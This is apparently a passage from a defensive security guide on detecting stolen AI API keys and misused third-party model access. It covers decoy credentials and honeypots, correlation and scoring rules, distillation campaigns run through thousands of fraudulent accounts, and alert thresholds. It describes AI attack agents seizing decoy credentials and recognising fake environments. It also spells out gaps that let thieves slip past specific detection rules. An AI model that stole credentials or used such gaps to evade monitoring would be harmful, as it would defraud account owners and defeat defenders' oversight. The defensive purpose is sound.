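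An owner who watched the download count would have noticed too late, because Docker Hub's counter runs five to six minutes behind. The images also contained hidden alarms that would go off if anyone built, ran or opened a container from them. None went off in the first round and only three in the second, so an owner relying on such alarms would have missed nearly all the thefts.

In the second round, the researchers spread 200 images across all eight registries and varied the names. On Docker Hub, images with names that hinted at sensitive systems, such as "classified-rule-store", drew more than twice as many downloads per image as those with bland names. An organisation can name its decoys in the same way, although a name that sounds too valuable may put off a careful human thief.

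### Validate, wait, exploit

Almost every bot began by querying AWS for the key's owner, and about half of the addresses did nothing else. The AI keys followed a pattern that the researchers call "validate-wait-exploit". The OpenAI keys were used in small bursts after each upload, then went unused for several weeks. About a month after the last upload, someone emptied the account through a single key, with the 143 large requests that a call limit would have missed. The Claude keys lasted until the researchers updated the images on day 8, and thieves then drained them in one day.

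The researchers speculate that thieves validate keys, sell them and leave them idle until a buyer uses them. This fits the market for resold access that Google describes, but the evidence for a long wait is thin because the month-long gap comes from one OpenAI account. The thief could also have been waiting to see whether the owner would revoke the key. Either way, a key that a thief has tested may still be dangerous after weeks without use.

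In the second round, none of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys with restricted permissions received a call that consumed tokens. The researchers conclude that the scanners can tell unrestricted keys from restricted ones, presumably from the responses to their first tests.

This finding is useful for keys that never need inference, such as one that only reads usage reports. It doesn't help a vendor that uses a model, because the vendor's key has to allow inference. The finding also affects the design of decoys, because a thief may test a key that can't run inference once and then abandon it, in which case a rule triggered by token use would never fire.

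### Ten seconds from theft to Bedrock

A smaller experiment recorded both the theft of decoy credentials and their first use. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a group of *honeypots*, computers set up to attract attackers, that offered fake `.env` files. Developers often keep keys in `.env` files. The fake ones contained short-lived AWS credentials for a role that was denied all permissions, and any use of them triggered an alert.

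On 29 August 2026, a rented Google Cloud machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials from a honeypot. Ten seconds after the honeypot generated them, the machine sent 19 requests to Nova Micro, the cheapest text model Amazon offers on Bedrock. AWS refused all 19. The campaign continued for six days from six addresses and collected 52 sets of credentials, or 53 according to the post's summary.

The thief's script requested files that hold keys for Claude, OpenAI and several AI coding tools, switching between 43 and 473 false client names per run. Many of these names belonged to AI companies' web crawlers. But the requests to Bedrock on 29 August used a plain Go client name, the kind that Unit 42 lists as a sign of stolen keys. A rule on client software would therefore have been more likely to catch the Bedrock requests than the file requests.

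On 3 September a machine in Brussels tried one of the decoys on Bedrock, again ten seconds after taking it. The attempt revealed a theft by a machine that never appeared in the honeypots' web logs.

A second group of thieves took the credentials with one set of machines and used them from another, so a rule that searched the AWS log for the address used in the theft would have found nothing. The decoy's identity still linked the theft to the use. These thieves made 34 calls in one second to look up limits on sending email and text messages, and showed no interest in models.

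The post's claim that a thief can't tell a decoy from a real key holds only until the first refusal, because AWS's error message included the policy's name, `legacyOwnerAccess-DenyAll`. Anyone who read that name would know the key was worthless and might suspect a trap. The alert has gone out by then, but a less revealing name would take no extra effort and might keep the thief busy for longer.

### Amazon's decoy AI services

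Decoy keys reveal which requests a thief makes, and a decoy AI service can also reveal what an attacking agent is working on. Amazon runs MadPot, a worldwide network of decoy sensors, some of which imitate AI services. AWS reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, these sensors captured requests from agents running on ARTEX, the attack framework that also appeared in Microsoft's investigation. The requests included the agents' operating memory from real campaigns.

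Agents expose this memory because a language model doesn't normally keep anything from one call to the next, so the agent's software has to resend its instructions, notes and earlier results with each request. If the service that receives them is a decoy, its operator can read them all. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Pirater pour survivre* ("Hacking to survive"), dates Amazon's report to 13 November and explains that the attackers stole keys to AI models and used them to power their own agents. An agent that depends on stolen access has to keep looking for new services, so it is likely to try a decoy eventually.

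Amazon described another decoy on 3 December, a server for the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. One of the server's fake tools seemed to hand out cloud credentials. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the intruder chose this tool 348 milliseconds after reading the tool descriptions and had tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then requested an API key for Bedrock. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the intruder was an AI agent, because a carefully written script could be as fast.

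Few visitors to a decoy server get that far. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment from May to July 2026 in which about 1,000 sources reached a similar server and 24 exploited it. Thieves used three of the stolen credentials on a live AWS account, and in two cases they tried to run Bedrock models. Contact with a decoy server is therefore a much weaker sign of abuse than use of a decoy credential, and only credential use deserves an urgent alert.

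### The validity check as an early sign

Thieves who collect keys in bulk almost have to test them. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) reports that a scanner flagged at least one possible secret in 76.9% of the images it covered. But only three of the 1,100 flagged strings that the researchers examined were plausible live credentials. At that rate, a thief has to go through about 370 strings to find one that might work, and the easiest way to do that is to test them automatically.

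Attackers test a key before running up charges on it. The gap was days for one key in the October case and weeks for the OpenAI account in the Stony Brook study. An owner who noticed the first test and revoked the key the next day would have lost almost nothing in either case.

Every test of a decoy key raises an alert, but a rule for real keys has to allow for legitimate programs that make the same requests. Deployment tools often call `GetCallerIdentity` when they start, to check that they are in the right account, so alerting on every call would produce more alerts than most organisations could handle. A first-occurrence rule works better if it combines the principal, the action and the network operator, because it then does not raise an alert when a vendor's deployment tool starts from its usual network.

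For a third party that only makes inference calls, the organisation can be stricter and alert on any identity check or any request to a service unrelated to the work. Larkfield has no reason to look up the retailer's email quota, so one `GetSendQuota` record from its key would be enough to trigger an alert. A filter that keeps only changes or only successful calls would hide many of these early signs.

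A key for an AI provider's own service is harder to monitor this way. A thief may be able to test it with a request that uses no tokens, such as listing the available models, and the customer's usage page may not show that request. In that case, only the provider can send an alert before the spending starts.

Sometimes the interval is too short for an alert to stop the first calls. The Tokyo machine tried to call a model ten seconds after the theft, and with a working key those calls would have gone through. But nineteen short requests to a very cheap model would have cost almost nothing, so an alert that reached someone quickly would probably still have come before the serious damage.

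### Misuse that never touches a decoy

Decoys can't detect a contractor who misuses access the organisation granted. If a Larkfield employee drafts a novel with `lark-eval`, or calls `support-4` with the lead tester's credential, no decoy is involved. The people who reached Claude Mythos reportedly already had a contractor's credential, so they didn't need to search for keys. Decoy *addresses* that followed Anthropic's naming pattern might have caught any wrong guesses.

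A thief who steals a session token through a fake login page may never see the files that contain the decoys. A thief who does see them may still try a real key first. If a folder contains one real key and three decoys, a thief who tries them in random order has a three in four chance of trying a decoy first. The order matters less when a bot tries every key within seconds, but a patient person who picks the most promising key can avoid the decoys. A lack of alerts is therefore weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

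AI agents seem to be less careful. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs of ARTEX in AWS. Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes. Tracebit sells the decoys and chose where to put them, so a company with a handful of decoys among thousands of files should expect worse results. In other tests, some agents recognised that Tracebit's AWS environment was fake.

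### From bait to real keys

Real keys also leak in the places where the Stony Brook researchers put their bait. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) found secrets in 8.5% of about 337,000 images. The bots had no obvious way to detect that the new nginx copies were bait before trying the keys, so the timings probably apply to any AWS key in a newly published Docker Hub image. An owner who publishes a key this way should revoke it at once, because deleting the image doesn't affect copies that bots have already downloaded.

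The timings apply less well to older or better hidden keys. The bots worked from a list of recent uploads, and the honeypots served their files to anyone who requested them. A key in a contractor's private repository may go unnoticed for years. Real intrusions can be just as fast once they begin. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, timed the November 2025 attack on an AWS account from first access to administrator rights, and Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* records 56 requests in 141 milliseconds during another intrusion. But neither figure includes the time the credentials were exposed before someone used them.

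Losses are even harder to extrapolate. Thieves emptied the researchers' accounts, but those had limited balances, and a company account without a spending cap can lose far more. A key that still works may also have been stolen already. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) reports 199 valid credentials in Docker Hub images, 81 of them for AI services. Thieves may have missed some of these, but others could already be in the waiting phase, tested and ready for a buyer.

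## Combining signals into one alert

A new network, a new client program or a request to list the available models is weak evidence of theft on its own, because each usually has a harmless cause. If every such sign raised an alert, analysts would have no time to investigate any of them properly. *Correlation* joins several events or alerts that share an identity, a source or a period into one finding, so the analyst sees a combination that is harder to attribute to harmless causes.

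Bousseaden's *Prioritizing Alerts Triage with Higher-Order Detection Rules* describes this approach at Elastic, where 65 rules that each look for one kind of behaviour produce nearly 8,000 alerts a day in each production cluster. Rules that look for combinations, mostly among those alerts, produced about 30 a day over a 15-day period. These figures measure workload but not accuracy, since Bousseaden doesn't report how many of the 30 were real attacks or how many attacks the combination rules missed.

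Weak alerts are still useful. Elastic lets a rule's author mark the rule as a *building block*, which keeps its alerts out of the analysts' default view but lets other rules search them. For example, a contractor's first use of a model could trigger one of these hidden alerts, and a second rule could raise a visible alert only if a refused request or a connection from a new network follows.

### Four ways to join events

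Sigma (2024), an open format for detection rules that programs translate into the query languages of different SIEMs, defines four basic forms of correlation:

| Sigma's name | Condition | Example for third-party access |
|---|---|---|
| `event_count` | Enough matching events | One principal calls one model 500 times in an hour |
| `value_count` | Enough different values in one field | One address fails to log in to 20 different accounts in an hour |
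| `temporal` | Several rules all match, in any order | One key looks up a quota and calls from a new network within an hour |
| `temporal_ordered` | Several rules match in a set order | One account fails to log in ten times and then succeeds |

Each form has a grouping key and a time window, which Sigma calls `group-by` and `timespan`. The two counting forms usually detect repeated activity of one kind, as in the volume limits and the password-spraying rule. The two temporal forms link different kinds of activity.

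One correlation can also build on another. In Sigma's own example, one rule matches a single failed login, a second counts ten failures by one user within ten minutes, and a third fires if the same user then logs in successfully within ten minutes. By default, Sigma generates only the outermost query, so an analyst would get no alert for a guessing attack that failed. An organisation that wants those alerts too has to request the inner rules' queries separately.

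The order of events can matter a lot. Suppose a vendor's employee changes a password and logs in at nine, and a forgotten program then fails to log in ten times with the old password. A rule that ignores order would fire, but one that requires the failures to come before a successful login wouldn't, unless the employee logged in again soon afterwards.

Some products can't run every type of Sigma rule. AlphaSOC, a security vendor, doesn't support the ordered type, though it does support the types for sums and averages, which would suit a limit on tokens. Sigma requires the program that translates a rule to stop with an error if the SIEM lacks an essential feature. If the SIEM can join events but can't check their order, the program should at least warn the user.

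Some systems also join events only within fixed periods, such as clock hours. Two events ten minutes apart fall into different hours one time in six, and the rule then misses the pair. One of Bousseaden's published queries is described as using a 24-hour window, but it groups alerts by calendar day, so it wouldn't join an alert at 23:50 to one at 00:10 the next day.

### Listing the models, then calling one

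A thief with a stolen AWS key may not know which models it can reach, and the easiest way to find out is to list them. An Elastic rule dated 5 June 2026 links such a listing to a later model call made with the same access key within 15 minutes. In Sigma's terms, it is a `temporal_ordered` rule grouped by access key.

The first step matches a successful `ListFoundationModels` request to Bedrock from a long-term AKIA key. The second step matches a successful call to `InvokeModel`, `Converse`, or the streaming version of either. It doesn't have to check the key type again because the rule joins only events with the same key.

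Because the rule groups events by key, it still detects a thief who lists the models from one country and calls a model from another, but a thief with two keys can escape it by listing with one and calling with the other. Grouping by the whole AWS account would detect this too, but in a busy account some application calls a model every few seconds, so almost every listing would raise an alert.

The usual harmless cause is a developer's first day. For example, a contractor's new developer receives a personal key on Monday morning, lists the models at 9:40 to find the exact name of one, and sends that model a test question at 9:46. The data that the query reads can't distinguish the developer from someone who stole the key.

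Elastic tells analysts to find the key's owner, compare the address and client program with the owner's usual ones, and search source code and secret scanner alerts for the key. They should also check whether many more calls followed. A developer on their first day has no usual address or client program to compare with, so the key's age is probably more helpful. If the developer started at 9:00 and the key was created at 9:30, the call is very likely harmless, but a two-year-old key listing models for the first time is more suspicious.

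Besides the thief who never lists the models, the rule misses one who waits 16 minutes between the two steps. It also misses one who calls a model through the newer `bedrock-mantle` endpoint, because the query matches neither that endpoint's event source nor its `CreateInference` action.

In the October 2026 case, the attackers apparently mapped the available models on a large scale only after the flood of calls had started. If they used a long-term key and this listing request, the rule would have fired about half an hour into a flood that lasted thirty hours. That is late, but quickly revoking the key would still have prevented most of the calls.

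A sequence can also include a missing event. Elastic's *Event correlation (EQL) rules* gives the example of a login without a matching logout. This could work well for a vendor that sends all its staff's calls through its own gateway. If a call uses the vendor's key but has no entry in the gateway's log, that suggests somebody has a copy of the key.

### One key in several regions

Bedrock sets quotas separately for each region, so a thief who has used up the quota in one region can continue in another. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock activity InvokeModel multiple regions* describes a `value_count` rule that detects a long-term key calling models in more than one region. The rule groups activity by key and counts distinct regions instead of calls. A thief who made one call in each of five regions could trigger the rule, although the calls would barely change the key's volume.

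Datadog's description doesn't state how many regions trigger the alert or within what period. The right limits depend on normal use. A company with customers in Europe and America may call models in two regions all day, while a contractor's test program has little reason to use more than one. An alert for calls to two regions within an hour would therefore be sensible for the contractor but useless for the company. The rule originally targeted AKIA keys. Datadog added a case for temporary credentials in December 2024 and a search for Bedrock's own long-term keys in October 2025.

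Datadog classifies the rule under discovery, the stage when an intruder finds out what is available. But calls in several regions may equally come from an intruder who is already using the system heavily, so an analyst should check the call volume at once.

AWS can also spread calls across regions through cross-region inference, where a customer sends every call to one region and AWS runs some of them elsewhere. The October attackers avoided most rate limits this way. A rule that counts the regions in which the caller made requests would count only one. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Cross Region Possible Inference Abuse* instead checks for calls that AWS ran in a different region from the one that received them, and combines this with high token use. The region mismatch alone would barely help detect misuse, because every legitimate customer who uses cross-region inference also produces it.

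Vendors sometimes leave the analyst to combine the signals. Another Datadog rule detects failed `InvokeModel` calls from one access key, and Datadog instructs the analyst to look for successful calls in the same period. A `temporal_ordered` rule could make that check automatically and raise the severity when a success follows several failures.

### Adding up the evidence for a principal

A sequence rule detects only the combination of signs it was written for. *Entity scoring* is more flexible because each sign adds points to a principal's score, and the SIEM raises an alert when the total passes a limit, whichever signs contributed.

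The points have a basis in probability. A sign's *likelihood ratio* is the share of misuse cases with that sign divided by the share of ordinary cases with it. If the signs are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely, multiplying the prior odds of misuse by each sign's ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose that a principal's day involves misuse with odds of 1 to 10,000. For an organisation with 200 principals, that is about one day of misuse every 50 days. Here are three signs with invented frequencies:

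| Sign | Days with misuse | Ordinary days | Likelihood ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use of an expensive model | 60% | 3% | 20 | 13 |
| New network operator | 50% | 1% | 50 | 17 |
| New client software | 60% | 2% | 30 | 15 |

The new network has the highest ratio, but on its own it raises the odds to only 50 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.5%. An analyst who investigated every new network would find about one real case in 200. Adding the expensive model multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to 9%. All three signs together multiply the original odds by 20 × 50 × 30 = 30,000, giving 30,000 to 10,000, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

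The points for each sign are ten times the base-ten logarithm of its ratio, rounded to a whole number. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so the SIEM only has to add the points. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, a principal needs 40 points to reach even odds, and the three signs total 45.

The organisation can use its own logs to measure how often a sign appears on ordinary days. It will rarely have enough confirmed thefts to measure how often the sign appears during a theft, so those figures are mostly guesses based on published incidents. The ordinary-day rate still limits how high the ratio between the two can be, and therefore how many points the sign can deserve. A sign that appears on 3% of ordinary days can't have a ratio above about 33, even if every thief produces it.

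The points also have to expire. If the first use of an expensive model happens on 3% of ordinary days, an honest principal would show this sign about 11 times a year and reach 143 points from it alone. With the frequencies above, each sign should count once a day and expire at midnight or, better, after 24 hours. Detecting a slower thief takes a longer window, but then the organisation has to measure the frequencies again over that window, because an honest principal shows more signs in a week than in a day.

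Most scoring systems only add points for warning signs, but the absence of a sign is also evidence. In this example, half of the thieves use a familiar network, compared with 99% of ordinary principals, so a familiar network should subtract three points. Leaving out such deductions makes every score slightly too high.

Bousseaden recommends feeding combined alerts into risk scores for computers and users, but warns that a noisy basic rule adds false alarms to every combination that includes it. Risk points assigned by intuition years ago can cause the same problem. A rule's severity is a poor substitute for a likelihood ratio, because severity mainly reflects how bad the event would be if the alert were correct. For example, deleting a guardrail is severe even if a vendor's maintenance program does it every night.

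### Two signs with one cause

The 75% is correct only if the signs are independent, and often they aren't. When a vendor moves its program to a new server, the network operator and the client software may both change on the same day, producing two signs with a single cause.

Suppose a new network operator appears on 1% of ordinary days and new software on 2%. Suppose also that on half of the days with a new operator, the cause is a server move that also brings new software. The two signs then appear together on 0.5% of ordinary days. Multiplying their separate frequencies would give 0.02%, which is 25 times too low.

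Thieves' signs also tend to occur together, which offsets part of the error. If every thief who connects from a new network also uses new software, the pair appears in 50% of misuse cases. Its ratio is then 50% divided by 0.5%, or 100, instead of the 50 × 30 = 1,500 we got by treating the signs as independent. With the corrected ratio, all three signs give odds of 2,000 to 10,000, and the probability of misuse falls from 75% to 17%.

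An alert that is right one time in six may still be worth reviewing. But an organisation that believed the 75% figure might block the key automatically, and five times out of six it would be blocking a vendor that had only changed servers.

The simplest fix is to group signs that probably share a cause and count only the highest score in each group. Here that would leave the new network and the expensive model, giving a probability of 9%, which is somewhat too low but much closer to the true value than 75%. The organisation can also measure directly how often the pair occurs. With 200 principals, a combination that appears on 0.5% of each principal's ordinary days turns up about once a day, so a month of logs contains around 30 examples.

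Even with grouping, some legitimate events can cause false alarms because they affect signs in several groups. A product launch may bring a new server, new software and an expensive new model on the same morning. A developer's first day produces a new key, a new address, a first listing and a first call, and a system that scored each separately would rate theft as almost certain.

Bousseaden writes that each extra detection multiplies the likelihood of a real attack, provided the detections are independent. Elastic's published queries can't check whether detections are independent. Several count how many different rules fired on one computer, so ten repeats of one alert count only once, but two rules that respond to the same software update still count as two.

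It is better to combine signals from different parts of the process. A leaked copy of the key in a public repository and a call from a new network have few harmless causes in common, so together they are much stronger evidence of misuse than a new network and new software.

### When every account looks ordinary

Scoring each principal separately fails when one operator spreads the work over hundreds of accounts. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which doesn't offer its Claude models commercially in China. The operators in these cases were AI companies that used Claude for *distillation*, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and legitimate when a company uses its own models or has permission.

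Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributes more than 16 million exchanges to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which comes to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account over the whole period. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives figures for later campaigns, from which the daily average per account follows:

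| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Fewer than 6 |
| Zhipu, one pipeline | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |

Even at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, the average account made about 36 exchanges an hour, though some accounts may have been much busier. A limit of 500 calls an hour wouldn't have flagged the average account, and neither would a peer baseline if the peers were companies with a modest chat application. But in total, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributed to Alibaba.

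Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing helped to link accounts in DeepSeek's earlier campaign. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which a program distributes requests evenly among accounts to increase speed and avoid detection. Even distribution can itself be a clue, because independent customers rarely have such similar traffic at the same times.

The content of prompts can also link accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its insights with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, but variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. If 300 accounts sent 30,000 such prompts, each would have sent an average of only 100.

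A provider could search for this with a `value_count` rule that removes the parts of each prompt that vary, fingerprints the rest, and counts how many different accounts sent the same fingerprint in a day. In the Alibaba case, a program added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, so many requests must have had a passage in common. But every customer of a popular coding tool may also send identical instructions, so a shared prompt shouldn't be enough to link accounts without a second connection.

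The provider can then join connected accounts into clusters. If accounts A and B paid with the same card, and B and C send the same unusual prompt at the same times, all three may belong to one operator, and the provider can apply a limit to their combined calls. But even one overly broad rule, such as linking everybody who uses the same university network, may merge two unrelated clusters and hundreds of students into one. Rare connections should therefore carry more weight, as rare signs do in a score. For example, forty accounts sharing a payment card are much stronger evidence of a single operator than forty accounts sharing an email provider.

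A cluster of accounts may belong to a reseller rather than to the company that wants the outputs. Anthropic found proxy services that resell access, including one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. It also found that some accounts Alibaba used had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Payment details and network addresses therefore tend to identify the reseller, and telling its customers apart requires examining the content or other details of their requests.

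Moonshot made linking its accounts harder by using different types of account and several routes to Claude. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that relied on home internet addresses, disposable emails and virtual payment cards, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a spare pool of accounts. For this reason, Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation and act against all its accounts together instead of banning them one by one.

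Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it hasn't published its thresholds or how many innocent customers its systems linked by mistake. But the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) have made similar accusations in a joint US government advisory on distillation, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax among others.

According to the advisory, the companies deliberately spread their requests over several AI providers, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that pass requests to many models) so that nobody sees the whole campaign. Some aggregators also remove the details that identify users. The agencies recommend correlating activity across all these businesses. They also suggest signs that can be detected in a single account, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance, or usage far above what would be expected for its subscription. Anthropic had corroboration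 from other companies in some cases, but a provider without such partners can link only its own accounts.

A company that rents a model can apply the same idea to its vendors. If a vendor has five principals and each makes 450 calls an hour to one model, none reaches 500, but together they make 2,250. The company can add these up using only the list that links each principal to a firm.

### Late records, wrong clocks and different names

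A rule that joins records can miss a match when one of them arrives late. Elastic's list-then-call rule runs every ten minutes and searches the last 30 minutes. Suppose a thief lists the models at 10:09 and calls one at 10:24, but the record of the call takes seven minutes to reach the SIEM. The 10:30 run finds only the listing. The 10:40 run finds the call but looks back only to 10:10, so it misses the listing by a minute and the rule never fires.

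A longer look-back fixes this, but it slows queries and produces repeated alerts that the SIEM has to suppress. Rules that search other rules' alerts add more delay. If the basic rule and the combining rule each run every ten minutes, the combined alert can come almost 20 minutes after the records arrive. That is too slow for the fastest thefts, so a sign that justifies an alert by itself, such as the use of a decoy key, should trigger one without waiting for a second sign.

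Clock differences cause trouble mainly when the records come from different organisations. If a vendor's gateway clock runs two minutes fast, a request that passed through the gateway may have an earlier timestamp in the cloud provider's log than in the gateway's. A rule that requires events in a set order would then miss a real sequence, and a rule that flags calls with no earlier gateway entry would raise false alarms about legitimate calls. Matching by request identifier avoids the problem if both logs contain one. Otherwise the organisation can measure the difference with a few test calls, or use a rule that ignores order and has a slightly wider time window. A log that records local time without a time zone is worse, because it can be wrong by several hours.

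Matching names across sources takes the most work. Larkfield's lead tester may appear as an email address in the login log, an AKIA key in CloudTrail, `lark-lead` in the scope table and an employee number in Larkfield's own gateway. A rule that joins on exact matches would treat these as four different people. Sigma's *aliases* solve part of this problem by letting a rule treat differently named fields as one, such as the source address in one log and the destination address in another. They don't help when the values themselves differ, so the organisation also needs a table that maps each identifier to a single principal, with start and end dates because a role or an address can pass from one person to another.

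Some records have no value in the field a rule joins on. Bousseaden's query for joining network and computer alerts drops every record without an address. A rule that joins by principal shouldn't drop records without a principal, because failed requests of this kind may be the first trace a thief leaves. It can group them by source address instead, as a count of failures does.

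## False alarms, missed cases and the choice of threshold

Combining signals reduces false alerts but never eliminates them. The share of alerts that are false depends partly on the rule and, to a surprising extent, on how rare misuse is.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose an AI provider has issued 2,000 credentials and a rule checks each of them once an hour, or 48,000 checks a day. On an average day, five of those checks cover real misuse. The rule raises an alert in 90% of the checks that cover misuse (its *detection rate*) and in 0.1% of the harmless checks (its *false-alarm rate*).

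The rule then produces about 4.5 correct alerts a day and 48 false ones, which is a precision of about 9%. It judges 99.9% of harmless checks correctly, yet ten out of eleven alerts are wrong, because harmless checks outnumber the others by about 9,600 to one. Improving the detection rate barely helps, whereas a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate makes a big difference:

| Version of the rule | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
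|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 | 48 | 9% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 5 | 48 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 4.5 | 4.8 | 48% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.001% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 90% |

Five cases a day is also a lot for 2,000 credentials. If each credential were misused on one day in 10,000, the odds used earlier for scoring principals, there would be one case every five days. About one in 270 of the original rule's alerts would then be correct.

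Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out this problem for computer security. If *b* is the base rate (the share of checks that cover misuse), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions a day, each of which leaves ten records. Even a detector that never misses an intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be correct. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alerts are correct. All the anomaly detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for this office.

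As Axelsson acknowledged, the example fits short attacks better than stolen credentials, because someone posing as a legitimate user may leave many more records. An hourly rule has ten chances to detect a thief who uses a key for ten hours. If the hours were independent, a strict rule that detects only 30% of the hours with misuse would still catch the thief 97% of the time. The hours usually aren't independent, because a thief who stays under the limit in the first hour will probably stay under it in the tenth. Misuse that is slow or spread over many credentials can stay under a simple limit indefinitely.

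*Accuracy*, the share of all checks that a rule judges correctly, is a poor measure when misuse is this rare. A rule that never fired would be right in 47,995 of the 48,000 checks, an accuracy of 99.99%.

### What an alert costs and what a miss costs

Raising a threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and the detection rate together, so somebody has to decide how many missed cases a quieter rule is worth. One way is to put a price on both kinds of error. Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes for an alert, which costs $20, and a missed case costs $5,000. With invented but plausible rates for three thresholds, the daily costs are:

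| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Cost of alerts | Missed cases | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 485 | $9,700 | 0.25 | $1,250 | $10,950 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 52.5 | $1,050 | 0.5 | $2,500 | $3,550 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 8.3 | $170 | 1.5 | $7,500 | $7,670 |

The middle threshold is the cheapest of the three as long as a miss costs between about $880 and $34,600, so the organisation doesn't need a precise figure for that cost. Going from the high threshold to the middle one adds 44 alerts a day and catches one more case a day, at about $880 per extra case. Going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 432 alerts a day but catches only one more case every four days, at about $34,600 per extra case.

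Different credentials can justify different thresholds. The high threshold is probably right for a key with a $200 spending cap, at least if the key doesn't give access to anything sensitive. The low threshold may be worth the extra false alarms for a key that could run up $46,080 a day, the figure in Brucato's worst-case estimate.

The cost assigned to a missed case should include only the loss that an alert would have prevented. If someone reads a cost report every morning, a theft that the rule misses may last a day instead of a month. A cheap daily report can therefore justify a higher threshold for the rule.

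The calculation also assumes that analysts investigate every alert with the same care. At the low threshold, investigating 485 alerts a day would take about 162 hours, the work of 20 people. Well before alerts reached that number, analysts would start to close them without reading them, and the real detection rate would fall well below 95%. Axelsson inferred from research on power stations, mills and ships that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time.

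An organisation can also choose when to act on an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that responding to every signal is expensive because so many are false, but detection is useless if nobody responds. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" to address this problem. Waiting for a second sign makes sense for a capped key that appears in a new country, but not for a key that can spend thousands of dollars an hour.

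### Correct alerts that need no action

Security teams often report precision far below 9%, although they don't all mean the same thing by a false positive. The best-known figure comes from *99% False Positives* by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022). They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and examine alerts. Five of the centres were in Britain, one in Bulgaria and one in India.

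The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate. In the survey, one participant reported that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed false positives were *benign triggers*, in which a rule correctly detects the activity it was written to detect, but the activity has a legitimate business reason. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep.

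Other false alarms come from rules that take too little context into account. One centre had a customer that sold a folding "drop table". Each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because `DROP TABLE` is also a command that deletes data. The centre couldn't switch the rule off without missing real attacks.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted the different kinds of alert at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They had 115 million network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022. Their percentages appear to cover the last 14 million, which start in December 2020. Here is their classification, with examples from third-party AI access added:

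| Type | Share of alerts | Example for an AI system | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | 0.01% | A thief runs a model with a customer's key | Revoke the key |
| Attack attempt | 27% | Somebody tries a revoked key and the service refuses | Record the source address |
| Benign trigger | 49% | A contractor's agreed load test passes 500 calls an hour | Allow it until the test ends |
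| Unknown | 24% | Nobody can explain a burst of calls | Ask the vendor |

Yang and colleagues reserve the term "false positive" for harmless activity that a tool wrongly identifies as an attack. A rule that counts each streamed call twice would produce false positives. Correcting the rule fixes these, but a benign trigger may call for an agreement with the vendor instead. External security tests, for instance, made up 38% of the benign triggers in Illinois.

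Precision depends on what counts as a correct alert. It was 0.01% when only successful attacks counted and 27% when attempts counted too. Neither figure applies directly to AI systems, because the data came from the network of one research centre that deliberately lets outside researchers connect. Still, an organisation that reports its rules' precision should state whether a refused attempt with a stolen key counts as misuse.

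The 0.01% is also less informative than it looks, because 1,101 of the 1,154 alerts that the researchers matched to five attacks came from a single break-in, after which the attacker used the machine to attack other machines. An employee's account used to secretly mine cryptocurrency produced one alert, probably on a day with 24,921 alerts. Counting alerts gives the break-in over a thousand times the weight of the mining, so it's better to count cases as well.

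Better rules would produce fewer useless alerts, but there has been little guidance on how to write them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the rules in use at a commercial security operations centre, reports no known earlier practical guideline for designing good rules.

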